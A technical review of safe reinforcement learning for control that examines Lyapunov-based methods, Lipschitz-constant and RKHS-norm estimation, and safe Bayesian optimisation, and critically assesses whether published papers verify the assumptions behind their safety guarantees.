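The experiments with networks also started from a random policy, which might not respect the limit, rather than from the feasible baseline that the theorem requires. Once a run had found a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe.

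*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to continuous actions such as motor torques. The method requires an inequality at every state, so infinitely many states give infinitely many inequalities. One of the paper's two algorithms, θ-projection, replaces these with a single inequality averaged over states the previous policy visited, and treats the effect of a policy change as approximately linear.

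The budget argument would still hold if the inequality held on average over the states that the *new* policy visits, because the limit d₀ also applies to an average. But the samples come from the old policy, which may hardly ever have visited those states. With the paper's choice of slack, the averaged inequality is the same constraint that an earlier method, constrained policy optimization, uses without any Lyapunov function.

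Their other algorithm, a-projection, corrects each action separately. If the policy network proposes action a, the baseline would take action b, and g is the rate at which L rises with the action, the corrected action is

a − λg, with λ = max(0, (g·(a − b) − ε) / (g·g))

For a = 0.3, b = 0, g = 2 and ε = 0.1, λ is 0.125 and the corrected action is 0.05, which uses exactly all the slack. The printed formula adds λg instead of subtracting it, which would move the action to 0.55, further from safety. The correction applies the inequality at every state the robot visits. But g comes from a trained network, and the straight-line approximation is accurate only near the baseline's action.

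Chow and colleagues therefore claim "near-constraint satisfaction", and say that their methods maintain safety during training if function approximation errors are ignored. Their robot navigation task set a limit of 100 on the total energy of collisions, but all the algorithms they tried settled above it. They attribute this to approximation error, randomness in the task and an overly strict limit. They then used one of the learned policies to drive a real Fetch robot about 500 metres through an office. The robot avoided walls and people but wobbled in a way it had not in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped.

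These results do not prove stability. Han, Tian and colleagues object in *Reinforcement Learning Control of Constrained Dynamic Systems* (2020) that both of Chow's methods only keep a cumulative sum under a threshold, so nothing brings the system back after a slight disturbance.

### Lyapunov critics and the averaged decrease

Actor-critic methods train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic evaluates it, usually by estimating its long-run cost. Several groups use a Lyapunov function as the critic and aim directly for stability.

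Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, restate a theorem that four of them published in 2020. Let c(s) be the squared distance of state s from the goal, capped at some maximum c̄, and let L lie between α₁c and α₂c. The system converges to the goal in mean square if

E[L(s′) − L(s) + α₃c(s)] ≤ 0

for some positive α₃. The average runs over all the states that the system visits from the start to infinity. The theorem assumes that the distribution of states settles to a unique stationary distribution, and that runs can start anywhere in some neighbourhood of the goal. It says nothing about model error or Lipschitz constants.

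A single inequality on the average change in L is a much weaker test than checking for a decrease at every state. Suppose L falls by 0.01 on 990 sampled steps and rises by 0.5 on the other ten. The average change is −0.0049, so the inequality holds, although a check at every state would fail on those ten steps. The average also excludes states that no run visited.

The stationary-distribution assumption has to make up for this. Once the distribution has settled, L has the same average over next states as over present states, so the two terms cancel, leaving α₃ times the average of c at most zero. In the long run, the system is therefore practically always at the goal, which is close to the theorem's conclusion. The choice of L makes no difference in this limit.

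Han and colleagues note that checking the inequality would take a very large, possibly infinite, number of samples. Their 2026 theorem is meant to need only M runs of T steps. It adds an assumption about how fast the distribution settles, expressed by a number γ between 0 and 1. If the sampled average is at most −ε and T is at least ((α₂ + α₃)c̄/ε) to the power 1/(1 − γ), the system is stable with a probability that rises with M and T.

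These two conditions contradict each other. The changes in L along a run add up to its last value minus its first, so an average change of −ε requires L to fall by at least εT. L stays between 0 and α₂c̄, so εT can be at most α₂c̄. But the condition on T implies that εT is at least (α₂ + α₃)c̄, which is larger. In the paper's experiment, c̄ is 1,000, α₃ is 0.005 and α₂ must be at least 0.01. With α₂ = 0.01, L can never exceed 10, yet the theorem requires it to fall by at least 15. No data can satisfy both conditions, so the theorem as printed cannot be used to certify anything. The simulation provides separate evidence for the new algorithm, which balanced a pole on a cart and brought the cart to its target position. The standard algorithm, REINFORCE, failed to do this.

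The theorem in the 2020 paper by Han and colleagues concerns a different property, ultimate boundedness, which means that a constraint function eventually falls below a level η and stays there. The theorem also uses an averaged decrease, but counts only the unsafe states, where the function is at least η. The average covers every step up to the last one at which the system could still be in an unsafe state. If there were no last step, the distribution would settle and the terms in L would cancel as before, making the required strict decrease impossible. The system must therefore leave the unsafe states for good. The theorem again needs a stationary distribution but no model. It cannot apply to a system that Gaussian noise can push into an unsafe state at any time, and no finite set of runs is enough to identify the last step.

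During training, these methods encourage the Lyapunov function to decrease but do not enforce this. For example, the algorithm in *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) handles its Lyapunov constraint with a learned Lagrange multiplier, which penalizes violations.

### Lyapunov functions learned from old data

Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, train the Lyapunov function L on a penalty called the Lyapunov risk. An earlier form comes from Chang and Gao, whose method Kushwaha and Biron review. The risk is the sum of the average amount by which L is negative, the average amount by which it fails to fall at a minimum rate μ, and the square of its value at the goal. Because L here depends on the action as well as the state, training can reuse transitions from older policies by inserting the action that the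 current policy would choose next.

Gill and Constantiescu propose two ways to obtain a certificate. One is to reduce the risk to zero. This is impossible with a positive μ, because L cannot decrease any further at the goal, so they suggest training with μ and certifying without it. Without μ, a function that is zero everywhere also has zero risk, so certification also requires checking that L is positive away from the goal. Zero risk on the samples also does not show that the conditions hold between them.

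Their other route relies on "almost Lyapunov" conditions, which, as Kushwaha and Biron explain, allow violations as long as each connected patch of violating states is small enough. Samples can reveal a patch, but its size depends on how quickly the change in L varies from one state to the next, so a Lipschitz constant or something equivalent is still needed. In the pendulum simulation, the new method left some violations along the test trajectories, though fewer than two older methods did. Gill and Constantiescu write only that the new method would have the largest region of attraction if the almost-Lyapunov conditions were validated.

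### Borrowing the guarantee from a baseline

Critic As Lyapunov Function (CALF), the agent in *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues, 2024), needs neither a dynamics model nor an average. It comes with a baseline policy that already reaches the goal. After each step, the program tries to adjust the critic so that its value at the present state is at least a fixed amount ν lower than at the last successful adjustment. The value must also stay between two limits that grow with the distance from the goal. If the adjustment succeeds, the learned policy picks the next action; otherwise, the baseline does.

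By Perkins and Barto's counting argument, the number of successes is finite. With a starting value of 10 and ν = 0.1, there can be at most 99, and after the last one the baseline chooses every action. The theorem states that if the baseline reaches the goal from every state with probability at least 1 − η, so does CALF. "Reaching" means coming arbitrarily close, which does not rule out leaving again. The proof is complete if the baseline always reaches the goal. If the baseline can fail, the proof needs a further argument, because it conditions on which success was the last, and that depends on what the baseline does afterwards.

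So the guarantee holds even if the critic is badly wrong. However, it requires a baseline that works from every state the learned policy might lead to, and the theorem does not limit what happens on the way. On a small wheeled robot, CALF achieved a lower total cost than two other learning methods after few training episodes.

### Which methods need which premises

The theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues requires both a bound on model error and a Lipschitz constant for the true dynamics. Wei, Shen and their colleagues also need an error bound. The theorems of Chow, Han, Yaremenko and their colleagues require neither. Gill and Constantiescu need neither for training, but they would need a Lipschitz constant or a substitute to turn their samples into a certificate. The remark by Chandra and colleagues about unverified premises is therefore a criticism of the model-based methods. For Chow's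 networks, the corresponding unverified premise would be a bound on the error of the learned Lyapunov function.

| Method | Assumptions on the dynamics | Assumptions on the Lyapunov function | Strength of guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017 | Bound on model error; Lipschitz constant | Given in advance, with a known Lipschitz constant; passes the test at every grid point | Convergence from a whole region, with probability at least 1 − δ |
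| Chow and colleagues, 2018, with tables | Finitely many states; exact transition probabilities; runs of limited length | Comes from a feasible baseline; inequality holds at every state | Expected constraint cost within the limit throughout learning; no stability |
| Chow and colleagues, 2019, with networks | No explicit model; samples from the system | Small error in the learned function and its straight-line approximation | Constraint approximately satisfied; no stability |
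| Han and colleagues, 2020 | Stationary distribution | Decreases on average over visited unsafe states | Constraint function eventually stays below a fixed level |
| Han and colleagues, 2026 | Stationary distribution; for finite data, a known settling rate | Decreases on average over visited states | Mean-square convergence with infinite data; none with finite data, as the conditions conflict |
| Gill and Constantiescu, 2025 | Continuous dynamics | Positive and decreasing everywhere, or with only small patches of violation | Stability if this holds between samples as well |
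| Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024 | A baseline that reaches the goal from every state | Critic falls by a fixed amount at each successful adjustment | Comes arbitrarily close to the goal; no limit on the path |

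## Whether data can establish a Lipschitz constant or a smoothness bound

Berkenkamp and colleagues need a Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics to space their grid, and a bound on the RKHS norm to compute β for exploration. Measuring the machine can show that a proposed value for either number is too small, but can never show that it is large enough.

### A bump between the samples

Suppose an engineer measures an unknown function f between 0 and 1 at points 0.1 apart, without noise, and gets zero every time. The data are consistent with a Lipschitz constant of zero. They are equally consistent with f having a triangular bump of height 0.5 between 0.425 and 0.475, where there are no samples. Each side of the bump covers a height of 0.5 over a distance of 0.025, so its slope is 20. A bump of the same height but half as wide has a slope of 40 and also fits the data, and still narrower bumps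 can be arbitrarily steep. Samples 0.01 apart would hit the first bump but could miss one a tenth as wide, with a slope of 200.

A single pair of samples can refute a proposed Lipschitz constant. If f were 1.0 at 0.4 and 1.3 at 0.5, the slope between them would be 3, and no smaller constant could be right. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that, because the constant is a supremum over all inputs, samples that do not cover every input can give a lower confidence bound for it but not an upper one. The paper suggests using the lower bound as an estimate, because it converges to the true constant, and reducing its confidence level so that it exceeds the true constant more often. A lower bound with 10% confidence may exceed the true constant up to 90% of the time, but the confidence level does not guarantee that it ever does.

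The same bump also prevents the samples from bounding model error. A model that predicts zero everywhere fits all eleven samples but is wrong by 0.5 at 0.45. A Lipschitz constant of 2, known from another source, would limit this model's error to 0.1, because f could rise by no more than that between neighbouring samples.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2024) argue in *On the Stability of Datatic Control Systems* that checking a Lyapunov function directly against recorded data requires a Lipschitz constant, because a function that is only known to be continuous can change a great deal over a tiny distance. They need the constant even at the recorded states, where the recorded action usually differs from the one the policy would take. If the recorded action is 0.3, the policy's action is 0.5 and the constant with respect to the action is 2, the state's rate of change under the policy is within 0.4 of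 the recorded one. Their algorithm finds the worst case within all such limits and tests whether the Lyapunov function still decreases. However, it estimates the constants from the same data, so a sharp change in the dynamics between recorded points can make the estimates too low and the test unreliable.

### Noise and close samples

Detecting a narrow bump requires closely spaced samples, but the closer the samples, the more noise distorts the slope between them. If each output can be off by 0.01, the difference between two outputs can be off by 0.02. That changes the slope by up to 0.2 when the inputs are 0.1 apart and by up to 20 when they are 0.001 apart, so noise alone can look like a bump.

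Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, correct for noise of limited size. Their estimate is the largest value, over all pairs of samples, of

(|y₁ − y₂| − 2e_y) / (‖x₁ − x₂‖ + 2e_x)

where e_y and e_x are the largest possible errors in the outputs and inputs. Take two samples whose measured inputs differ by 0.1 and whose outputs differ by 0.05, with both errors at most 0.01. The raw slope is 0.5 and the corrected one 0.25, but the true slope could be as high as 0.07/0.08, or about 0.88. The correction thus finds the smallest constant that the pair allows. This is the right number for refuting a claim and the wrong one for a safety margin.

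The learning theorem that Jin and colleagues cite limits how often new pairs of points have a slope above the estimated Lipschitz constant. This is weaker than their conclusion that, with enough data, the estimate is close to the true constant with high probability. With (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) independent samples, the share of new pairs with a slope above the estimate is less than ε with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes 300 samples. If a function on an interval of length 1 is flat except for a triangular bump 0.005 wide and 0.5 high, the bump affects just under 1% of pairs drawn uniformly from the interval. An estimate of zero would therefore satisfy the theorem's bound, although the true constant is 200.

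### What each estimator adds to the data

Getting more than a lower bound from samples requires an assumption that rules out such bumps. The simplest approach takes the largest observed slope and adds a margin. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) does this by rounding the slope up to the next value on a list fixed in advance. With the list 1, 2, 4, 8 and a true constant of 3, the estimate is valid once one pair of samples has a slope above 2. The paper proves that the estimate becomes valid after finitely many samples if they are drawn independently and uniformly from the whole domain. The number needed depends on how rare the steep places are, which the user does not know. With 300 random samples, the probability that all of them miss the bump of width 0.005 is about 22%.

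Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, estimate the Lipschitz constant from the distribution of all the observed slopes. They place a small curve around each slope, average the curves into a density and report the largest slope at which the density is still above a small threshold. Because the curves extend beyond the largest observed slope, the estimate is usually larger than that slope. The paper rejects an older family of overestimates, named after Strongin, as provably unreliable. One of these multiplies the largest observed slope by a safety factor, which does not help with the bump because the largest observed slope in that example is zero.

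Their theorem makes three assumptions. The region covered by the data must contain the steepest part of the function, the function must be twice continuously differentiable, and the samples must be uniform and random. If L is the true constant and q the number of inputs, some pair among n samples then has a slope of at least

(1 − δ)·L − C₀·δ

with probability at least 1 − 3·exp(−n·κ·δ^(2q−1)), where κ depends on q. The constant C₀ depends on how sharply the function curves at its steepest point, so for a narrow bump the limit can fall below zero and lose its meaning. The number of samples also explodes with the number of inputs. For δ = 0.1, and leaving κ aside, six inputs need ten billion times as many samples as one. Even then, the theorem only places the largest observed slope close to L, without proving that the reported estimate exceeds it.

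Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the method on five functions of one variable, without noise. With at least 100 samples and a threshold of 0.01 or less, every estimate exceeded the true constant. For |cos πx|, whose true constant is 3.14, the average estimate from 100 samples was 3.36. Some of the functions had corners, so the method also worked where the theorem does not apply. But |cos πx| reaches its steepest slope at six places in the tested interval, so that slope is much easier to detect than the steepest slope of a single bump.

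Fiedler and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues for results on how many samples such estimates need. A finite number can suffice only if something limits how fast the slope changes. Suppose it changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. Between two samples 0.1 apart, the true slope equals the measured slope at some point, so the measured slope plus 0.5 is an upper bound on the true slope throughout that interval. The limit of 5 also rules out the bump, because even a rounded version of the same size needs a slope that changes by 3,200 per unit. But this limit is itself a Lipschitz constant, for the derivative of f, and the data cannot confirm it either.

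### A constant from a Gaussian process prior

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, assume that the unknown function is a random draw from a Gaussian process with a known kernel. The derivative of such a function is also a Gaussian process, so they can bound its largest value with a chosen probability. Their formula for the bound uses the kernel, the size of the region and the permitted probability of failure. The samples affect the bound only if the user fits the kernel to them.

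The formula gives a Lipschitz constant of about 38 for a single input on an interval of length 1, with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and a failure probability of 1%. Under the same assumptions, the slope stays below 3 with more than 99% probability. Nearly all of the excess comes from one term with a factor of 12√6, which covers the largest value over the whole interval. In Lederer and colleagues' own example, the constant was 10 to 100 times too large.

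They consider this harmless, and it is for their own error bound, which multiplies the constant by the spacing τ of a grid. The grid is used only in the proof, so nothing has to be computed at its points and τ can be tiny. They set τ to 10⁻⁸, so even a constant of 1,000 adds only 0.00001 to the bound. A smaller τ requires a larger scaling factor, but the factor grows slowly. For a square region with sides of length 10 and a failure probability of 1%, reducing τ from 0.01 to 10⁻⁸ raises the factor from about 6 to just under 10.

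A computer has to test every point in the grid that Berkenkamp and colleagues use, so overestimating the Lipschitz constant adds computation. A constant ten times too large makes the grid up to ten times finer along each axis and gives it up to a million times as many points for a machine with six state variables.

Fiedler and colleagues object to what the probability means. In safe Bayesian optimisation the unknown function is fixed, and only the measurements are random. The 99% probability given by Lederer and colleagues is also over functions drawn from the prior. If the actual machine's function has a bump that such draws almost never have, the 99% gives no information about that machine.

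### Why the RKHS norm is harder to bound

Noise-free samples also bound the RKHS norm from below. Among all functions that pass through the data, one has the smallest norm, say 5. The true function may be the sum of this function and another that is zero at every sample. The squares of their norms add, so if the second function has a norm of 12, the true function has a norm of 13. A larger second function can give the true function any larger norm.

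Fiedler and colleagues conclude from a survey of the known ways to express the norm that practical knowledge gives no number for it. Some expressions use the function's values at finitely many points. These work for every kernel, but computing them generally gives only lower bounds, and they need exact values, while experiments give noisy ones. Others write the norm as a weighted sum of coefficients or, for kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs, as an integral over frequencies that penalises fast variation. Fiedler and colleagues find these useful for intuition but not for computing an upper bound.

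The frequency version shows why this is difficult. For the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), a ripple of 6 radians per unit of distance adds roughly 8,000 times as much to the norm as a slow variation of the same height and extent. A ripple only 0.001 high therefore adds about as much as a slow variation of height 8, but its slope never exceeds 0.006. An engineer could safely ignore this ripple when estimating a Lipschitz constant, but would have to rule it out to bound the norm.

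A function with a corner, such as the triangular bump, has no finite norm for this kernel. Tokmak and colleagues regard the finite-norm requirement as mild because, for many kernels, functions with a finite norm can approximate the true function as closely as desired. But these approximations don't supply a bound on the norm, because if the true function lies outside the space, their norms grow without limit as they get closer to it. Fiedler and colleagues add that the true function can lie outside the space even when the kernel is of the right type, if its length scale is wrong.

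Overestimating the norm doesn't solve the problem either, because a large enough norm widens the error bound until nothing counts as safe. In an example by Tokmak and colleagues, a guess of five times the true norm left the algorithm with no setting it could try. Fiedler and colleagues ask what a "very conservative" guess would be when nobody has a sense of the norm's scale. They conclude that safety should not depend on this number where every failure has serious consequences.

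### Estimating the norm with random functions

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, reply that data can at least improve on a guess. Their algorithm first uses a neural network to predict the norm from two inputs: the norm of the Gaussian process mean and how densely the samples cover the space. It then generates random functions that fit the samples and requires the bound to be at least the average of their norms plus a margin. In one example, where the true norm was 1 and the algorithm generated 5,000 random functions, the required bound fell from 5.71 with five samples to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50.

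The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over finitely many random functions can be from the average over infinitely many. Relating either average to the machine requires a separate assumption, that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. Generating more random functions cannot make this true if the program draws them from too narrow a range. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions that violate the assumption, and that the risk is greatest when the true norm is large, the samples are few and the range is narrow.

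They also tested a case where the range was much too narrow. The true norm was 2, and SafeOpt, with an assumed norm of 0.4, made unsafe experiments while PACSBO did not. They concede that the theoretical guarantee had become practically worthless at that setting, so the result is evidence for the neural network's prediction. On a real Furuta pendulum, which a rotating arm keeps upright, PACSBO took 15 samples without a failure.

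The 2025 successor by Tokmak and colleagues replaces the average with a ranking. Out of 1,000 random norms, the program may discard just under 80 of the largest and take the next one as the bound. With the paper's settings, there is 99% confidence that the true norm is below the bound with a probability of at least 90%. Together with the usual error bound, this gives a probability of at least 89% that all experiments are safe, which is a weak guarantee for a machine that must not fail.

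The guarantee for all iterations together is less secure than the one for a single iteration. According to the proof, the algorithm keeps the smallest bound found so far. If each bound fails 10% of the time, the smallest of them can fail more often, yet the paper gives the same 90% guarantee for all iterations jointly.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the bound was too low for two, well within the permitted 10%. These functions were sums of kernels, like the random ones, although their norms followed a different distribution. The test therefore supports the method for functions of this kind, but it does not show that a real machine's performance score is such a function.

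The ranking still depends on the true norm behaving like another draw from the distribution of the random norms. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this assumption "implies a sampling oracle", since nobody can sample from the distribution that the true function comes from, and that their random functions amount to a prior on the unknown function. They also argue that a norm fixed in advance is prior knowledge too and cannot adapt to data. Their own settings allow norms of up to 500. Their method uses more information than a guess, but it replaces an assumption about one number with an assumption about a distribution.

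Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety on a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit instead, but Tokmak and colleagues point out that both are usually unknown too.

### Samples that must already be safe

Estimating a Lipschitz constant or a smoothness bound requires samples, and during safe exploration each sample must be safe. But the algorithm needs that constant or bound to know which samples are safe. Fiedler and colleagues therefore reject Lipschitz estimation where safety is a hard requirement from the first experiment.

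Suppose a controller's score is almost constant for gains between 1 and 2, with slopes of at most 0.1, but collapses just above 2.1. An engineer who has sampled only gains between 1 and 2 estimates a Lipschitz constant of 0.1. If the lower limit on the score at a gain of 2 is 0.75 and the safety threshold is 0.5, SafeOpt then accepts every gain up to 4.5. Taking smaller steps reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the samples taken so far do not limit how steeply the score can fall in the next step.

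Both *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* and Chakrabarty and colleagues assume uniform samples, which would have to include gains above 2.1. Tokmak and colleagues expect the largest norms in the unsafe areas, so they argue for local norms, computed on small cubes around the existing samples, to keep steep behaviour far away from slowing exploration nearby. This makes the algorithm less cautious where caution is unnecessary, but each local norm still depends on the same assumption about random functions.

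Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this circularity by using archival data from earlier operation. They want a safe first policy, so they compute the constant before learning starts. Their result then depends on the assumption that the data include the steepest part of the function. For the pendulum, the effect of gravity is steepest in the upright position, so records of balancing would include it. If the pendulum had always leaned between 40 and 60 degrees from upright, the steepest slope in the records would be at most 77% of the true maximum.

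### Rates of change from physics

Engineers often know something about a system that does not come from sampling. Lederer and colleagues write that simplified physical models often provide a bound on the Lipschitz constant for control systems, and they take the constant as known in their simulation of a robot arm.

If the engineer knows only that the pendulum's rod is between 0.45 and 0.55 metres long, the angular acceleration due to gravity, (g/ℓ)·sin θ, still changes by at most 9.81/0.45, or about 22, per radian. Ranges for the mass and the friction coefficient give similar limits for friction and torque. The equation does not allow a narrow bump, so the bound holds at every angle, including those that nobody has measured.

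This proof covers the machine only if the equation is complete. A bearing that catches at one angle, for example, would produce the kind of bump that the equation excludes. In the pendulum experiment of Berkenkamp and colleagues, ranges for the mass and the friction would have been enough to bound the unknown remainder. But if the remainder contains effects that nobody has modelled, physics gives no constant for it.

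Physical knowledge also helps less in safe Bayesian optimisation, where the unknown function is a performance score. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its state by a constant a at every step. When a is close to 1, so is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. But if the state starts at 1, after 100,000 steps it is about 0.00005 when a is 0.9999 and about 22,000 when a is 1.0001. A score based on the final distance from the goal therefore changes greatly when a changes by 0.0002, so an engineer who knows how fast the machine responds may still have no useful limit on how fast the score can change with a.

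## What published papers do about their assumptions

Chandra and colleagues write that Lyapunov-based methods derive their guarantees from two assumptions, bounded model error and a Lipschitz Lyapunov function, that are "rarely verified empirically". The remark appears in the introduction to their traffic paper, where they list three shortcomings of earlier work that they set out to fix. They cite four papers in support but don't count how many papers verify the assumptions.

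The citations support the claim only in part. The theorems in the two papers by Chow and colleagues make neither assumption. The paper by Fisac and colleagues (2018) relies on reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a machine can still avoid failure. Its framework also keeps checking its model against new measurements while the machine runs, so it is a poor example of an unverified assumption. The remaining citation, the 2017 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues, makes both assumptions, and its experiment settled one of them.

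The remark settles the Lipschitz constant of the Lyapunov function but leaves out the constant of the true dynamics, which is much harder to obtain.

Measurements can refute an error bound or a Lipschitz constant but cannot establish one, so neither can be "verified empirically" in the literal sense. Readers can reasonably expect authors to say which premises they have only assumed, and to run their experiments with the values their proofs require.

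### The scaling factor in safe Bayesian optimisation

The best-documented finding on the second point comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, which uses the same error bound β·σ but no Lyapunov function. Fiedler and colleagues reported in 2024 that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of replaced the valid β with a heuristic. Berkenkamp et al. (2016) and Turchetta et al. (2016) used β = 2, Helwa et al. (2019) and Baumann et al. (2021) used 3, and Sukhija et al. (2022) used 4. The original 2015 SafeOpt paper does not give its exact settings, but Fiedler and colleagues infer from its description that it also used a heuristic.

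Anyone can look up these cases, so the finding is much stronger than a bare "rarely". But the list includes only papers that a group of experts happened to know, and the group was arguing for its own proposed replacement.

Two obstacles pushed authors towards heuristics. The usual formula for β contains the information term γ, which is awkward to compute and makes β larger than necessary. It also contains the RKHS norm, for which engineers have no number. For γ there is a remedy. A formula that follows from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, published in 2012, replaces it with a quantity calculated from the actual measurements:

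β = ‖f‖ₖ + (R/√λ)·√(2·ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

Here λ is the noise variance that the user gives the Gaussian process, K is the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of measured settings, I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. The determinant grows more slowly when measurements are taken at the same or similar settings. With R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and a kernel of height 1, the second term is 4.8 after ten measurements at a single setting and 10.1 after ten at settings far apart.

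Fiedler and colleagues note that machine learning researchers have seldom used this result. They also report that error bounds from a similar formula are often not much wider than the heuristic ones. However, the formula still includes the norm, so β has to exceed it. Because the formula is sufficient but not necessary, a β of 2 might cover a function with a norm of 10, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

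Some variants popular in robotics leave out the Lipschitz constant when they compute the safe set, so safety depends on β·σ alone. Users often refit the kernel's parameters during the optimisation, and theory for this is only slowly emerging.

### The pendulum experiment of Berkenkamp and colleagues

Berkenkamp and colleagues also used β = 2 in the pendulum experiment of their 2017 paper, which does concern Lyapunov learning. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. The first policy was optimal for the simplified starting model but stabilised the simulated pendulum only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and control was much better.

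The paper properly checks three of its premises. It computes a conservative Lipschitz constant for the policy from the policy's network. Its Lyapunov function, V, is the long-run cost, stored on a triangulated map of the states and linear on each triangle, so the slopes are known exactly. The paper uses local Lipschitz constants instead of one global constant and states that this does not affect the guarantees, which is right if the local area includes every possible next state. For example, if V changes by at most 2 per unit near the predicted state but by 6 a little further out, the constant of 2 is valid only while the error bound keeps the true next state in the flatter part.

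The third check was for flat spots and extra minima in V away from the goal, because the theory requires V to have none. On a triangulated map, an extra minimum always includes at least one corner, so a graph search over neighbouring corners can find it.

That search does not show that V falls along trajectories. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that a long-run cost must fall because each step uses up some of it, but their experiment discounts the cost, so later costs count for less. With a discount factor of 0.98, a step with an immediate cost of 0.1 from a state with V = 10 raises V to 9.9/0.98, or about 10.1. This does no harm here because the test at the grid points checks the decrease anyway.

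The paper did not treat its assumptions about the pendulum itself in the same way. It set β = 2 because the theoretical error bounds were too cautious for efficient learning. It acknowledges that this gives a high-probability decrease condition for each state separately, not for all states jointly. But Theorem 2 needs the joint bound, and the paper still says its practical algorithm keeps the safety guarantees and gives up only the exploration guarantees. If the model's errors at 100 states were independent, the probability that at least one exceeded two standard deviations would be about 99%. Errors at neighbouring states tend to rise and fall together, so the true probability is lower, but it is still higher than the 5% for a single state.

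The test at the grid points also needs L_f, the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics. The paper's description of the experiment doesn't give a value for L_f or a way to find one.

In simulation, where the true region of attraction is known, the certified region lay inside it. This confirms the conclusion for one pendulum but not the assumptions behind it, because the very cautious formula for L_Δv may have made up for a β that was too small.

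Later researchers have criticised this method mainly for a different assumption. Wendl, As and colleagues object in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) that it relies on resetting the system by hand at every time step. As, Sukhija and colleagues write in *ACTSAFE* (2024) that it needs a simulator that can generate transitions on demand, which rules out ordinary learning on a running machine.

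### Eight recent papers

The table below shows how eight papers from 2025 and 2026 handle these assumptions. Four of them, by Chandra, Wei, Shen, Tokmak and their colleagues, are discussed in earlier sections. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) trains a Lyapunov function for robot arms. The other three cap an expected total cost and use no Lyapunov function, but they make similar assumptions about the dynamics. They are a paper by Wendl and colleagues, a 2025 conference paper by As and colleagues, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

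This is a convenience sample. It favours papers that discuss error bounds openly, and the three without a Lyapunov function come from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich. It gives examples of current practices but cannot show how common they are.

| Paper | Assumption | Status | Evidence given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chandra and colleagues | Lipschitz constants of the Lyapunov function and world model | Enforced, but incompletely | Spectral normalisation of the networks |
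| Chandra and colleagues | Bound on model error | Estimated | Average error on held-out data |
| Wei and colleagues | Lipschitz constants of the Lyapunov function and policy | Enforced | Limits built into the networks |
| Wei and colleagues | Bound on model error | Assumed | None; the user supplies it |
| Shen and colleagues | Bounds on the errors in dynamics and cost | Estimated | Comparison with known dynamics in a linear example |
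| Tokmak and colleagues | RKHS norm | Estimated | Norms of random functions that fit the data |
| Cirrincione and Fagiolini | Lyapunov function positive away from the goal | Enforced | Its mathematical form |
| Cirrincione and Fagiolini | Limit on the slope of the Lyapunov function | Enforced | Normalised layers; a computed value of about 600 |
| Cirrincione and Fagiolini | Small model error | Assumed | Training penalises departures from the equations of motion |
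| Cirrincione and Fagiolini | A safe torque exists in every state | Estimated | Empirical certification |
| Wendl and colleagues | Lipschitz constants of the dynamics; RKHS norm | Assumed | Described as standard |
| Wendl and colleagues | Safe starting policy | Assumed | In simulation, cautious training under varied physics |
| Vignola and colleagues | RKHS norm | Assumed | Described as standard |
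| Vignola and colleagues | Enough sampled models | Assumed | Few or no violations in experiments |
| As and colleagues | Lipschitz constant of the dynamics; RKHS norm | Assumed | Described as common |
| As and colleagues | Safe starting policies | Assumed | In camera-based tasks, a warm-up period replaces them |

Designers enforce assumptions about the functions they build. None of the eight papers proves an assumption about a real machine, and three of them justify the hardest assumptions by noting that other researchers also make them.

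Chandra and colleagues enforce their Lipschitz assumption by limiting the stretch factor of every layer to 1, so the product of the factors cannot exceed 1. Yet they report Lipschitz constants of 2.41 for the Lyapunov function and 1.23 for the world model, supposedly from these products. Their Lyapunov function also squares the network's output and adds a term that grows with the square of the distance from an uncongested state. Its slope therefore increases without limit as congestion grows, so no product of layer factors can bound it. They do say that their limits fall short of formal verification.

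Cirrincione and Fagiolini make their Lyapunov function positive by construction, with V(x) at least 0.001·‖x‖². They also derive a limit on its slope, about 600 within a distance of 3 from the goal, but this figure omits the second of two terms in their formula, which could add as much as about 180. They call their constants conservative but "quantitatively meaningful". In their robust theorem, the model error multiplied by the slope of V reduces the stability margin.

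Suppose that V should shrink at a rate equal to its own value, and that the model's velocity error can reach 0.01. With a slope of 600, the error can add 6 to the rate of change of V, so V is sure to fall only where it exceeds 6. But the guaranteed minimum of V at a distance of 3 is 0.009. To guarantee from these constants alone that the state stays within that distance, the model error would have to be below 0.000015. The trained function may behave far better than its worst-case constants, but then the evidence for stability has to come from something other than those constants.

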